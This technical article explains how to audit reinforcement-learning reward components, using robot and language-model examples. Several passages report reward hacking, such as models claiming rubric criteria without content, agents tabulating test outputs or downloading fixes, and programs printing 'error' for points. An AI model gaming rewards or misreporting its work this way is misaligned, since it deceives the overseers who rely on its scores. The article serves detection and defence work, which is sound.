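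Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, give another reason to keep components apart. They worked with medical questions whose answers a language model judged against a list of criteria, grouped into five classes such as accuracy and completeness. Their theorem says that a weighted average of the class scores has a lower variance than any single class score. If every class has variance σ², no two classes have a correlation as high as ρ, and βₘ is the share of the weight on class m, then:

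variance of the average < σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)(β₁² + ... + βₙ²))

With five equally weighted classes and ρ = 0.3, the average score has less than 44 per cent of the variance of a single class's score. Lan and colleagues checked this on 5,000 questions with 16 answers each. The combined score had a variance of 0.10, compared with 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes.

Two answers can therefore differ a lot in accuracy but only a little in the combined score. However, the theorem assumes equal variances. If one class hardly varies, the average can easily vary more than that class does.

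The theorem is less useful for explaining why training on a combined score works less well. GRPO divides by each group's standard deviation, so shrinking all the differences in a group by the same factor leaves the advantages unchanged. Lan and colleagues got better results by training on one class at a time, for example 0.788 against 0.762 for their largest model. But the model that judged those results also supplied the training reward.

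### One value estimate per component

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that shows which reward components affected the policy's choices, information that a component log doesn't provide.

Their method, SAC-D, modifies soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that trains two kinds of neural network. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward expected after taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, with later rewards discounted. Training shifts the actor towards actions with higher estimates.

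In SAC-D, the critic has a separate output Qᵢ for each reward component, plus one for a bonus that SAC gives for varied actions. The expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so the separate estimates, multiplied by their weights, add up to the overall Q. To train them, the algorithm takes a saved step, draws a next action from the current policy, and computes a target for each component:

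targetᵢ = rewardᵢ + γ × Qᵢ(next state, next action)

Here γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.99, a spacecraft loses 0.3 for fuel at this step, and the critic predicts a further −10 for fuel from the next step on. The fuel target is then −0.3 + 0.99 × (−10) = −10.2, and the algorithm moves the fuel estimate towards it. All the estimates describe the same policy, the one trained on the total, so the fuel estimate predicts what this policy will burn, not the least that any policy could burn.

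Splitting the critic makes its task harder, and a simple version of SAC-D did worse than SAC. SAC trains two critics and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating rewards. The simple version of SAC-D took the lower estimate for each component separately. MacGlashan and colleagues instead took all the estimates from the critic with the lower total. With this change and a method for reconciling conflicting updates, SAC-D did slightly better than SAC overall on eight standard simulated tasks.

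### Why a large component may have little influence

MacGlashan and colleagues use the estimates to compute the "influence" of each component in a given state:

1. Take the action that the policy currently prefers.
2. Compute the gradient of the overall Q at that action, which gives the direction and steepness of the best small change to the action.
3. Remove one component from the sum and compute the gradient again.
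4. Measure the length of the difference between the two gradients, and multiply it by a fixed step size.

Because the estimates add up, this difference is the gradient of the removed component's weighted estimate. A component's influence therefore depends on how steeply its estimate changes with the action, not on how large the estimate is.

Suppose that in some state, a walking robot's estimated return from staying upright is 100 for every action, while its estimate for electricity falls by 2 for each extra unit of motor force. Staying upright supplies nearly all of the expected return, but only electricity affects the choice of action, because the robot expects the same 100 whatever it does. Likewise, a component that gives every answer in a group the same score has no influence in GRPO. A large subtotal in a component log therefore doesn't show that the component is guiding the policy.

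Influence can mislead because it is a local measure. If the preferred action is exactly at the peak of one component's estimate, that component's gradient is zero there, even if the component is what keeps the policy at that action.

### Two design faults that the estimates exposed

MacGlashan and colleagues found one fault in Lunar Lander, a standard task in which a policy lands a spacecraft, by comparing the critic's predictions for each reward component with the rewards that followed. Most matched well, but the prediction for the landing reward went flat near the end of the rollout, when it should have kept changing. The simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it gives the landing reward, and the policy's inputs stay constant during the wait, so the critic had no information about how close the reward was. Adding an input for the time since the craft stopped moving greatly improved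 the predictions.

The other case involved a two-legged robot that had to walk over obstacles. Early in training, the penalty for falling had far more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the predicted reward for moving forward was near zero. The robot had learned to stand still. The researchers started the weight on the falling penalty at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for collision penalties in driving. Across ten trials, the robot then made more forward progress early in training.

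They also plotted influence over a single rollout of this robot. The forward reward dominated except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and, later, when it could not get past an obstacle. In the second case, the penalty for falling kept it standing still. Someone who saw only the robot standing still could not tell whether it was stuck or avoiding a fall.

These demonstrations used well-studied tasks, and SAC-D eventually learned good policies on both without the fixes. The estimates can be wrong. In Lunar Lander, the prediction for crashes sometimes rose above zero, although a crash can only lose reward. The tool also needs a critic that estimates Q, which GRPO doesn't have.

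### Reconstructing a reward that has no written components

A reward model trained on human preferences usually gives a single score, with no components to log. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to recover components from a language model's behaviour. They only need to sample answers from the model before and after it was trained on the reward.

For each prompt, they take one answer from the trained model and four from the original. They then train a new network to give the trained model's answer the highest score of the five. A standard theory holds that training multiplies an answer's probability by a factor proportional to the exponential of its reward. If so, these scores equal the reward plus a constant for each prompt. An answer that became ten times as likely would score about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) higher than an answer to the same prompt whose probability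 didn't change. Different rewards can lead to the same behaviour, so the recovered reward would explain the change in the model but isn't necessarily the one its developers used.

The next step is to split this score into parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's internal activity as a combination of a few active "features" from a large set. The autoencoder takes as input the activity just before the final score. Because the score is a weighted sum of that activity, it is approximately the sum of a separate contribution from each feature. These contributions provide something like a component log, which this reward otherwise lacks.

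To find the features behind a shortcut, Beigi and colleagues collect answers that people already know to be hacked, and compute a hacking index for each feature:

index = (average contribution on hacked answers − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

They flag a feature if it raises the reward on hacked answers and its index is above 2. Suppose a feature for needless caveats usually contributes 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but contributes 0.5 on hacked answers. Its index is 3, so they flag it. If a feature for helpfulness usually contributes 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and contributes 2.1 on hacked answers, its index is only 0.2, so they don't flag it.

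They tested the reconstruction on five reward models whose scores they knew. The rank correlation between the reconstructed and real scores ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, so the 0.89 in the paper's abstract is the best of the five cases. The reconstructed and real scores put two answers in the same order 84 to 88 per cent of the time.

They also used the flagged features to detect hacked answers in three settings. A hacked answer had an 86 to 91 per cent chance of scoring higher on these features than an acceptable one, compared with 68 to 72 per cent when they used the proxy reward. In a setting where the reward favoured long answers, they flagged 22 features and grouped them into over-elaboration, restatement, needless caveats and padding with lists. The chance there was 88 per cent with the features and 79 per cent with a simple rule based on length.

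The hacking index requires about 100 to 500 hacked examples, so someone must already have recognised the shortcut, most likely by reading answers. The reconstruction also depends on differences between the two models. If the original model already made up references and training left that behaviour unchanged, nothing would lead the new network to give it a distinctive score.

### When no component registers the failure

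Splitting up the return can't reveal a failure that no component measures, such as the cleaning robot's broken vase. A component that measures a poor stand-in can also look fine, as the bleach did. In the slide experiments, Pan and colleagues measured empty space as areas where the pixels hardly varied. The model learned to add textured backgrounds to empty areas, which the program then counted as full, so a plot of that component would have shown an improvement.

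All the components can even improve while the slides get worse in some other way. When Pan and colleagues removed the penalty that keeps the policy close to the model it started from, the total rose to 3.89, compared with 3.35 for their full method, and all four layout measurements were better. But the model had dropped most of the designs it knew and was filling in a few safe templates. No component measured variety. The policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell sharply, but it was not part of the reward. They also tried an existing diversity measure, but it gave higher scores to slides that ignored the user's instructions. The repetition was easy to see in the slides, but only when several were viewed side by side.

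## How is a saved trace reviewed against the reward components?

A component audit has six steps:

1. List the failures that would matter in deployment, before looking at any scores.
2. Save the full trace, the value of each reward component at each step, and the version of the reward code.
3. Choose traces at random, at the extremes of each component, and where components disagree.
4. Watch or read each trace beside its component values, and label failures without seeing the total.
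5. State the suspected shortcut precisely and count it.
6. Test it, either by re-scoring the traces with the shortcut's effect removed or by comparing matched traces with and without it.

Published methods cover parts of this procedure. Robotics researchers have written detailed rules for blind evaluation, mostly to measure success rates. Teams that train language models have published ways to search and re-score thousands of saved runs.

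To see how the steps fit together, suppose a warehouse has to choose between two policies for a delivery robot. The collision component of the reward counts only contacts above 50 newtons (N), roughly the force of a 5 kg weight resting on a surface. The table gives the average reward per run.

| Component | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| Time | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Smoothness | −1.0 | −1.8 |
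| Collision | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Total | 9.5 | 11.3 |

Policy B delivers slightly more, saves time and has a smaller collision penalty. Only its smoothness is worse.

### List the failures first

Someone who already knows that policy B scores higher may excuse what it does. The warehouse should therefore write its list before anyone sees the scores, and the people who will work near the robot should help. *Mulligan* (2026), a paper on training physical robots, also fixes its success criteria in advance.

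The auditor notes beside each failure which component would measure it. A late parcel lowers the time reward, and a hard crash lowers the collision reward. But no component measures a robot that blocks an aisle, or one that pushes against a shelf with less than 50 N. These gaps are the first to examine. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, suggests asking a similar question about each component: what could the model get away with without it?

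Designers can also score trivial policies before training. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a language model to work as a team of agents in 147 task environments. They recommend checking that a policy which does nothing, always fails or always gives the same answer scores about zero. One of their environments asked the agents to write a graphics driver, and in 93 per cent of the visible tests of its compiler, the correct result was a failed compilation. The top three scores ranged from 0.71 to 0.76, and about 80 per cent of each came from rejecting every program. The best honest driver scored 0.37.

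Reviewers need a label for failures that nobody predicted, because no list of expected failures will be complete. Zarov and colleagues audited their environments before training, but they discovered many kinds of fault only later, in the rollouts.

### Save enough to recompute the reward

Verma saves one line of structured text for each rollout of a language model that answers questions by searching. The table lists each field and its use, with an adaptation to the delivery robot in the last column.

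| Field | What it is for | Robot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| run_id, step, sample_id, dataset | Linking the record to a checkpoint and a test | Training run, checkpoint, route |
| prompt_hash | Recognising repeated prompts without storing each in full | A code for the starting layout |
| completion_text | Extracting information again after the reward code changes | Video, states and actions |
| tool_calls | Finding excessive, invalid or missing calls | Motor commands |
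| tool_responses_digest | Checking whether retrieved text supports the answer, without storing huge logs | Contact forces and other sensor readings |
| reward_total | Recording the number used in training | The same |
| reward_components | Finding which component the policy is exploiting | The same, at every step |
| correct, f1, em | Recording whether the task succeeded, by word overlap (f1) or exact match (em) | Whether the parcel arrived intact |
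| grounded, num_queries, redundancy | Describing behaviour: use of evidence, number of searches, repeated searches | Shelf contacts, hard stops |
| format_error, parse_error, truncated | Finding failures that raise no alarm | Sensor faults, incomplete recordings |
| reward_version, parser_version | Reproducing a score after the code changes | The same |

Verma records each component once per rollout, which is enough when the reward comes at the end. But the robot receives reward at every step, so a reviewer needs each step's values to match them to moments in the video. Storing four components at 50 steps per second for two minutes takes only about 100 kilobytes, for 24,000 numbers.

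The log should also include the measurements the reward code uses to compute each component. If it records only the collision penalty, an auditor can't distinguish a 40 N contact that falls below the penalty threshold from no contact, because the penalty is zero in both cases. If the log also records the force, the auditor can apply a different threshold later.

Missing evidence can make an audit impossible. *EnvOS* (2026) presents a system for auditing agents that operate computers. In one check, the auditors tried to recompute archived rewards, but they couldn't fully recompute the pass verdict or the step-by-step reward in 13 cases of one class and 2 of another.

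The version fields matter because a saved score depends on the code that computed it. Verma's training software gave the reward function only the model's text and the reference answer, so separate code had to extract the searches and retrieved passages from that text. If that code changed, an old rollout could get a different grounding score even though the model's behaviour was the same.

Verma recommends saving every evaluation rollout, and a sample of training rollouts if there are too many to keep. That sample should be random, because nobody can later estimate how common a failure was if the software keeps only the best runs.

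### Choose random traces to measure how common a failure is

Suppose a failure occurs in a share p of all rollouts. One random trace misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent traces all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Therefore:

chance of seeing it at least once = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a failure occurs in a fraction p of traces, a random sample must contain at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p) traces to have a 95 per cent chance of including the failure at least once. When the failure is rare, this is about 3 ÷ p traces.

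| Failure rate | Random traces needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 35% | 7 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the failure rate were 1 per cent or more, the chance of finding no failures in 299 traces would be at most 5 per cent. Finding none doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

Robotics evaluations are often too small to find rare failures. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review of research on robot hands, a team at the Toyota Research Institute used 50 physical and 200 simulated rollouts for each policy, task and condition. A failure that occurs in 1 per cent of rollouts has a 39 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 50 rollouts, and an 87 per cent chance in 200. The team was comparing policies' performance, not looking for rare failures, but it also warned that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise.

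The formula holds only if reviewers recognise the failure whenever it appears. If they notice it only half the time, they need to review 598 traces instead of 299 to have the same chance of catching a failure that occurs in 1 per cent of traces.

It also assumes that the traces are independent, which repeated attempts at the same task may not be. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a language model for office work, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories that confirmed reward hacking in four, all attempts at the same task. A random sample of 299 of these trajectories would have had only about a one in four chance of including any of the four. Taking traces from every task would have included the faulty task, though the attempt chosen might have shown no reward hacking.

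### Choose unusual traces to find shortcuts

Random traces are an inefficient way to find a rare shortcut, so the auditor also looks at the highest and lowest values of each component. Zarov and colleagues ran an audit every one to three days during training, each covering between 10,000 and 100,000 sessions. They made four kinds of check:

- They looked for impossible records, such as a session with two final results or an infinite reward.
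- They measured how many sessions were lost to software faults.
- They searched for known signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files.
- They looked for many sessions with exactly the same score, and examined the three best sessions in each environment by rebuilding the agents' work and checking what it actually did.

When many sessions end with exactly the same score, it can be a sign that their programs give the same answer every time. In an environment where agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for computer programs, a program that always printed "error" earned 28.74 points. Of 225 sessions, 53 ended with exactly that score.

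Low scores also need review, because training discourages good work when a grader wrongly gives it a zero. Zarov and colleagues fixed incorrect grading or broken tasks in 34 environments.

These checks cover far more sessions than people could read, but they find only known signs and unusual scores. A new failure with an ordinary score could pass all four, so an audit also needs random traces. The auditor should also include traces from earlier in training, since *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns against inspecting only the latest high-scoring outputs.

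A large gap between two reward components is another reason to look at a trace. To compare them, the auditor can express each component as a number of standard deviations above or below its average, then pick the runs with the largest gaps. For policy B, these would include runs with a very good time and very poor smoothness. Occamy's audit used a similar signal: unusually high reward for little work.

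A training reward can also fail to track a measure of success kept out of training. Verma trained a search agent on five reward components, covering correctness, use of evidence, cost, repeated searches and valid tool calls. At step 1,000 the training score was about 0.50, but exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8 per cent to 19.9 per cent. About 88 per cent of answers were rated as grounded in the retrieved text. Verma's explanation is that the agent could earn reward for good search habits even when its answer was wrong. The traces to review would have been those with high grounding ratings and wrong answers.

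### Why unusual traces can't give a failure rate

Suppose a robot hits a shelf in 10 of 1,000 runs, and all 10 are among the 50 least smooth runs. A reviewer who watches those 50 will see the failure in 20 per cent of them, while one who watches the 50 smoothest will not see it at all. Both get a misleading picture of the true rate, 1 per cent, because they chose traces by smoothness, which is related to the failure.

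The 50 least smooth runs can still contribute to an estimate if the auditor also takes a random sample of the other 950. The overall rate is then:

0.05 × rate in the 50 + 0.95 × rate in the rest

Without the second sample, the second term is unknown. The auditor should therefore record why each trace was chosen and keep the groups separate.

*Mulligan* avoids a similar bias by measuring performance in sessions separate from training. Researchers often train a robot by having an operator take over when it is about to go wrong. Counting every takeover as a failure would make the failure rate too high, because operators step in before a mistake becomes irrecoverable, and some of those runs would have succeeded anyway.

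### Watch each trace without seeing the total

The reviewer plays the video of the delivery robot with the reward component values on the same timeline. Near the end of an aisle, policy B's smoothness reward drops sharply while its collision penalty stays at zero. In the video, the robot presses against a shelf to slow down, with a force of 40 N according to the saved sensor readings. The robot does this in 35 per cent of randomly chosen runs under policy B and 3 per cent under policy A.

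The higher average speed and lower average smoothness suggested hard braking, but a robot that brakes hard in open space would have produced the same pattern. The smaller average collision penalty was misleading, because policy B touched shelves far more often. Only the video showed that the robot was using shelves to stop. The force readings could have confirmed the contacts, but someone would first have needed a reason to check values below 50 N.

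Hiding the total reward, the policy's name and the checkpoint makes it harder for a reviewer to favour the expected winner. A reviewer who can see all the components could still estimate the total. A stricter method is to label the failures from the video alone before looking at the component values.

Robotics researchers use similar precautions when they compare policies. In an example from *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), the evaluator had no part in the training and didn't know which policy was running. The evaluator used an image overlay to match ten starting positions and ran each policy twice from each one. In *RoboArena* (2025), different institutions choose their own tasks and scenes, and compare pairs of policies without anyone knowing which is which.

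The timing of the recordings also matters. *Mulligan* cites a policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, then in none of 8 from identical starting conditions after an unrelated change to the laboratory. *Mulligan* therefore alternates the policies within one session. If the warehouse recorded policy A on Monday and policy B on Friday, a difference in shelf contacts might come from a change in the floor or the lighting.

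In text, a model may also describe its own work incorrectly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for a language model that reviews other models' answers. The reviewer must judge what an answer does, without assuming that the comments or explanations in it describe this faithfully. The same rule is useful for human readers.

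Labels should record the kind of failure, because different failures can get the same score. Verma separates searches that missed the evidence from searches that found it but led to an imprecise answer. Both count as wrong under exact match, but the first calls for a better search tool and the second for better answer extraction.

Reviewers should be able to answer "unclear". Occamy's audit left cases with missing evidence for a person to decide. Every case flagged in the first review received an independent second review, which could remove false alarms but could not recover failures that the first review had missed.

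### State the shortcut and count it

The statement should be precise enough that two people would count the same runs. "Drives roughly" is too vague, but a program can search every saved run for "touches a shelf with 10 to 50 N while braking" if the log includes force and speed.

The auditor should test such a program before trusting its count. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes the training of a search agent, tests its audit rules on three sets of traces: previously resolved failures, hacks invented to evade the rules, and normal runs, which are included to catch false alarms.

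Bora warns that randomness in a policy's actions can also produce false counts by pushing a measurement past a threshold on its own. For his humanoid, he switches the randomness off during evaluation and confirms contacts directly. But if the deployed policy will act randomly, its evaluation should include that randomness.

A count from a small sample is imprecise. With 100 random traces and a rate of 35 per cent, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. That sample is large enough to distinguish policy B from policy A, but not to distinguish 35 per cent from 30. Verma chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset, and one model's score fell from 66.7 per cent to 55.6 on a set of 500.

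In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge other models' answers to science questions against a list of criteria, called a rubric. The researchers noticed that one trained model often claimed to have satisfied the rubric without supplying the required content. They searched 4,096 of its answers for keywords and phrases typical of this shortcut and flagged 3,082, or 75.2 per cent. For a model prepared with a different method before the same kind of reinforcement learning, the figure was 1.7 per cent.

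Those percentages count matching phrases rather than confirmed shortcuts, so they can include honest answers and miss misleading ones. In another run, Wang, Shi and colleagues flagged answers with at least five bullet points that began with instructions such as "Discuss" or "Provide". They noted that this rule also catches legitimate how-to advice.

Published rates are hard to compare because audits define their cases differently. Occamy's audit confirmed a case only if it could link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. Braking against shelves might not count under that definition, but it would still matter in the warehouse. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on two language models, reports that the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2 per cent throughout training. But an automated grader set the reward to zero for runs in which it confirmed a hack, so the figure describes training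 with a countermeasure in place. It also leaves out any hack the grader didn't recognise.

### Re-score the traces without the shortcut

Counting the flagged answers shows how common the behaviour is, but not how much reward it earns. To measure the reward, Wang, Shi and colleagues had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with instructions not to give credit for mere claims and to quote the text that satisfied each criterion. A further check removed credit if the quotation was missing, was only a heading, or asked for an answer without giving one. Unflagged answers kept their original scores.

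| Stage | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| New instructions to the judge | 0.422 |
| After the check on quotations | 0.404 |

The average fell by more than half, almost entirely because of the new instructions. The other model's average fell only from 0.894 to 0.889. This small drop is weak evidence that the new grading is fair to honest answers, because only the flagged 1.7 per cent of that model's answers were regraded. Even if all of them had dropped from 1 to 0, the average would have fallen by just 0.017. Regrading a random sample of unflagged answers would be a better test.

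The auditor can recompute the delivery robot's collision component from the saved forces. If the new version subtracts 1 point from every run that includes braking against a shelf, policy A falls from 9.5 to 9.47 and policy B from 11.3 to 10.95, so B still scores higher. The penalty would have to exceed 1.8 ÷ 0.32, or about 5.6 points per such run, before A scored higher. The warehouse therefore has to decide how bad the contacts are, because detecting them isn't enough to change the ranking.

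Re-scoring applies to behaviour that has already happened. It can't tell the warehouse how a policy trained on the new reward would drive.

### Compare matched traces

Suppose policy B's runs with shelf braking average 5.3 points for time and its other runs average 3.3. The shortcut may not account for the full 2-point difference, because the robot may brake against shelves mainly on long, straight routes where it would be fast anyway. The auditor should compare runs with and without shelf braking that have the same route, load and starting position.

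For a stronger test, the auditor can repeat policy B's runs in a simulator with the shelves moved back a metre and everything else unchanged. If the robot now overshoots its turns, it was relying on the shelves to stop. If its driving and times stay the same, the contacts were probably incidental.

*Avalon-M1* describes a programming environment in which 24 of 66 sessions downloaded the task's source code or its published fix from the internet. Their average score was 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the other sessions. The gap is large, but it may partly reflect a difference in how easy the two groups' tasks were.

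In another environment, agents had to write a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. One agent built a table of the correct outputs for the public test programs. It scored 1,247, while the best honest score was 289. The environment already tested each compiler on altered copies of the programs, but only names and spacing differed, and the table still matched all 518 copies. Zarov and colleagues then altered the code more deeply without changing what each program meant, for example by adding redundant brackets. The table now failed on 98.6 per cent of the programs. A working compiler should handle both kinds of change. The first test missed the shortcut because it altered the wrong features.

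*DynaCF* (2026) applies the same idea to reward models trained to prefer one answer over another. It rewrites the preferred answer to remove a surface feature, such as formatting or unnecessary length, while keeping the content. It then measures the change in the margin, the preferred answer's reward minus the rejected answer's:

change = |original margin − margin after rewriting|

Suppose a reward model gives a bulleted answer 4.0 and the rejected answer 3.0, a margin of 1.0. Removing the bullets lowers the first answer's score by 1.4, to 2.6, so the margin becomes −0.4 and the model now ranks the other answer higher. Since the content didn't change, the bullets must have decided the original ranking.

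This works only if the rewrite preserves the content. When no valid rewrite exists, *DynaCF* sets the sensitivity score to zero. An auditor should record such a case as untested, because a zero would look like evidence that the reward model ignores the feature.

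## What did component records hide in a simulated humanoid?

Bora's paper describes several failures that went unnoticed in the training logs of one simulated humanoid, with enough measurements to show why. Some came from the reward, and others from the test that decided when to make a task harder or from the way Bora measured the results.

### The robot and its training

The robot is 1.91 m tall and weighs 69.35 kg. Its policy controls 11 joints, five in each leg and one that turns the waist, while separate controllers move the arms and neck. Fifty times a second, the policy receives the robot's velocity, tilt, joint positions and commands, along with a scan of the ground, and sets a target angle for each joint.

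The reward is a weighted sum of components, such as how well the robot matches a commanded velocity. Bora trained the policy for about 13,500 iterations, each of which collected 24 steps from each of 2,048 simulated copies of the robot, for a total of about 660 million steps. Training took roughly 14 hours on one laptop. It had four stages, each starting from the previous stage's policy: standing and walking with moving arms, walking at up to 2 m/s, fast arm movements, and leg movements copied from a reference.

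A curriculum, a schedule that makes tasks harder as the policy improves, controlled the terrain and the top speed. The checkpoints didn't save its settings, so the top speed dropped from 1.7 m/s to 1.0 m/s when the third stage began, and it didn't rise again for 2,000 iterations. The average score for matching the commanded velocity rose from 0.717 at the end of the second stage to 0.758 at the end of the third, but the robot had been practising slower walking. Bora recommends saving the curriculum level with the policy and comparing stages only on a fixed set of test conditions.

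All the measurements in this single-author paper come from simulations of one line of policies trained with one random seed. The simulation treats parts as solid when calculating their masses, and its motor limits differ from those of the motors Bora plans to use. The measurements below therefore provide little evidence of how common each fault is, but the derivations don't depend on them.

### A waist that stayed at its limit

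Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation for training on rough terrain. The penalty came from the settings for another robot that turns with its hips, but this humanoid has no hip joint that can do so.

The waist then turned to its 45-degree limit and stayed there on every step. Every logged statistic looked better than the corrected policy's. The average reward was 27.4, against 25.7 for the corrected policy, and the robot fell in 2.8 per cent of episodes, against 5.3 per cent. The rewards aren't strictly comparable, because the corrected policy's reward includes a waist component. But the twisted robot also fell less often, so someone choosing between the policies from the log would probably have picked it. A plot of the waist angle would have shown the problem at once, as a flat line at 45 degrees.

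A joint angle q can affect the return even if no reward component includes it, for example by shifting the robot's weight. Let g(q) be this indirect effect. If g rises across the joint's whole range, the best angle is the upper limit, however gentle the slope. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes requires the attribute to use up a resource, but here a slope that never changes sign is enough to push the angle to a limit.

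A penalty of μ(q − q₀)², where q₀ is the resting angle, moves the best angle away from the limit if its slope there is steeper than that of g:

slope of g < 2μ(upper limit − q₀)

Suppose the resting angle is zero and g rises by 0.1 per radian. The best angle is then 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) when μ = 0.1, and about 3 degrees when μ = 1. A weak penalty can therefore keep the joint from reaching its limit but still leave the robot badly twisted. Bora didn't measure g, so we don't know what this robot gained by twisting.

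In the final version, Bora gives the waist a target angle within 0.7 radians (40 degrees) of straight ahead, and sets the target to zero half the time. The policy observes the target and earns a reward of exp(−(q − target)²/0.2²) for matching it, where q is the waist angle. When told to turn 34 degrees, the first-stage policy held the waist between 28 and 36 degrees. Bora concludes that every joint the policy controls needs a reward component or a commanded target, but this one case can't establish such a broad rule.

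Other teams have found similar omissions in the rewards for robots that they later ran on hardware. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a policy for the four-legged Unitree Go1. In earlier attempts, the robot's joints briefly reached their limits and its calves scraped the ground when it walked backwards, so the team added penalties for both, including a weight of −100 for reaching a position limit.

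van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, first rewarded a Digit humanoid only for matching its commanded velocity and orientation. It learned to hop on both feet, which satisfied the commands. They got it to walk by adding a reward for having just one foot on the ground at some point in the previous 0.2 seconds.

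In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the reward initially omitted knee stress and posture. Energetic walking and kicking put so much stress on the real robots' knees that gears broke. The robots also leaned forward, which made them faster but often caused them to fall when the policy ran on hardware. The researchers added a penalty for knee torque peaks above 5 newton metres and a reward for staying within 11.5 degrees of upright. After that, the robots rarely broke their knee gears.

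### Why the robot crept when told to stand still

Bora's reward for matching a commanded velocity is a bell-shaped curve common in robot locomotion. When the command is zero and the robot drifts at speed v, the reward is exp(−v²/σ²). With σ = 0.5 m/s, a robot drifting at 0.2 m/s still gets 0.85 out of 1, although it would travel 12 metres in a minute.

The curve is flat at its peak, v = 0, where its derivative, −(2v/σ²)exp(−v²/σ²), is zero, so a very slow drift reduces the reward very little. Drifting also changes the rest of the return, by an amount g(v). For example, it may be easier to balance while stepping slightly forward than while standing still. If g has any positive slope at zero, the sum exp(−v²/σ²) + g(v) also rises there, so standing still isn't the best policy.

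To fix this, Bora subtracts λ|v| from the reward whenever the command is zero. The penalty for drifting then grows at rate λ from zero speed, so standing still scores higher than any slight drift if the slope of g at zero is less than λ. The table shows an example with g(v) = 0.4v and Bora's weight of λ = 1.5.

| Drift (m/s) | Tracking reward | Tracking reward + g | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
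| 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 0.05 | 0.990 | 1.010 | 0.935 |
| 0.10 | 0.961 | 1.001 | 0.851 |
| 0.20 | 0.852 | 0.932 | 0.632 |

Without the added penalty, the best speed in this example is about 0.05 m/s. A component log would show a tracking reward of 0.99, which looks nearly perfect, while a record of the robot's position would show it moving 3 metres a minute.

The proof shows that some drift is better than none, but not what speed is best. For a gentle slope, the best speed is roughly the slope of g times σ²/2, so fast creeping requires a strong incentive. Bora's policy crept forward on every zero command before the fix and drifted at 0.01 to 0.04 m/s afterwards. The paper doesn't report the earlier speed, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

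van Marum and colleagues also used a different curve for standing. Their velocity reward has the form exp(−5|v|) when the command is to stand and uses the squared error otherwise. At a drift of 0.05 m/s, the standing version gives 0.78, while the squared version would give 0.99.

An exponential tracking reward can also leave a robot too cautious. In *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), a robot trained with that reward alone never crossed the obstacle in front of it. The reward's bell-shaped curve is nearly flat far from its peak as well, so a stopped robot may gain little by starting to move slowly, which could explain why it never crossed. The researchers added a bonus for keeping the forward speed within a band around the commanded speed.

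### The leg lift that didn't happen

Bora also trained the policy to copy a reference motion in which the robot stands on one leg and lifts the other. A curriculum started with a smaller lift and enlarged it whenever the average tracking error was below 0.25 radians (about 14 degrees).

The average covered ten joints and every step of the motion. Suppose one joint misses its target by e during a fraction ρ of the motion, and every other error is at most ε. With J joints and T steps, the large errors add up to ρTe and the others to at most JTε. Dividing by the JT measurements gives Bora's dilution bound:

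average error ≤ ρe/J + ε

The curriculum therefore accepts any single-joint error smaller than J(0.25 − ε)/ρ. With ten joints, ρ = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, this limit is about 6.7 radians, more than a full turn, so no physically possible error in one joint could have stopped the curriculum.

In the actual run, the robot kept both feet on the floor, and its lifting hip missed its target by 59 degrees, or 1.03 radians. If that error lasted for 30% of the motion, it added only about 0.03 radians to the average, and the logged average was 0.06 to 0.07 radians. Requiring the robot not to fall didn't help, because it was unlikely to fall with both feet down.

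The curriculum enlarged the lift seven times, about as often as its rules allowed. Its test never blocked an increase, so the curriculum would have behaved the same way without it. Bora recommends logging how many increases the test blocks and treating a curriculum as unvalidated until its test has blocked one. A policy that learned quickly would also pass every check, so the lack of blocked increases doesn't prove that the skill is missing.

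Bora replaces the average with the largest error among the joints that the motion uses. The lifted foot must also reach a minimum height and carry less than 1 newton for a minimum share of the swing. The robot must be able to meet these thresholds. One version required the foot to be in the air for 50 per cent of the swing, but playing the half-size reference directly achieved only about 30 per cent. Bora suggests first playing the reference without the policy, then setting the threshold no higher than the result.

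A better test would have exposed the failure but not fixed it, because the reference motion was impossible. With the leg raised, the robot's centre of mass was 0.21 m to the side of its supporting foot. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting conditions and the exploration. Each changed the quantity it targeted, but none got the robot to stand on one leg. Someone reading a component log could have thought the robot was making progress throughout.

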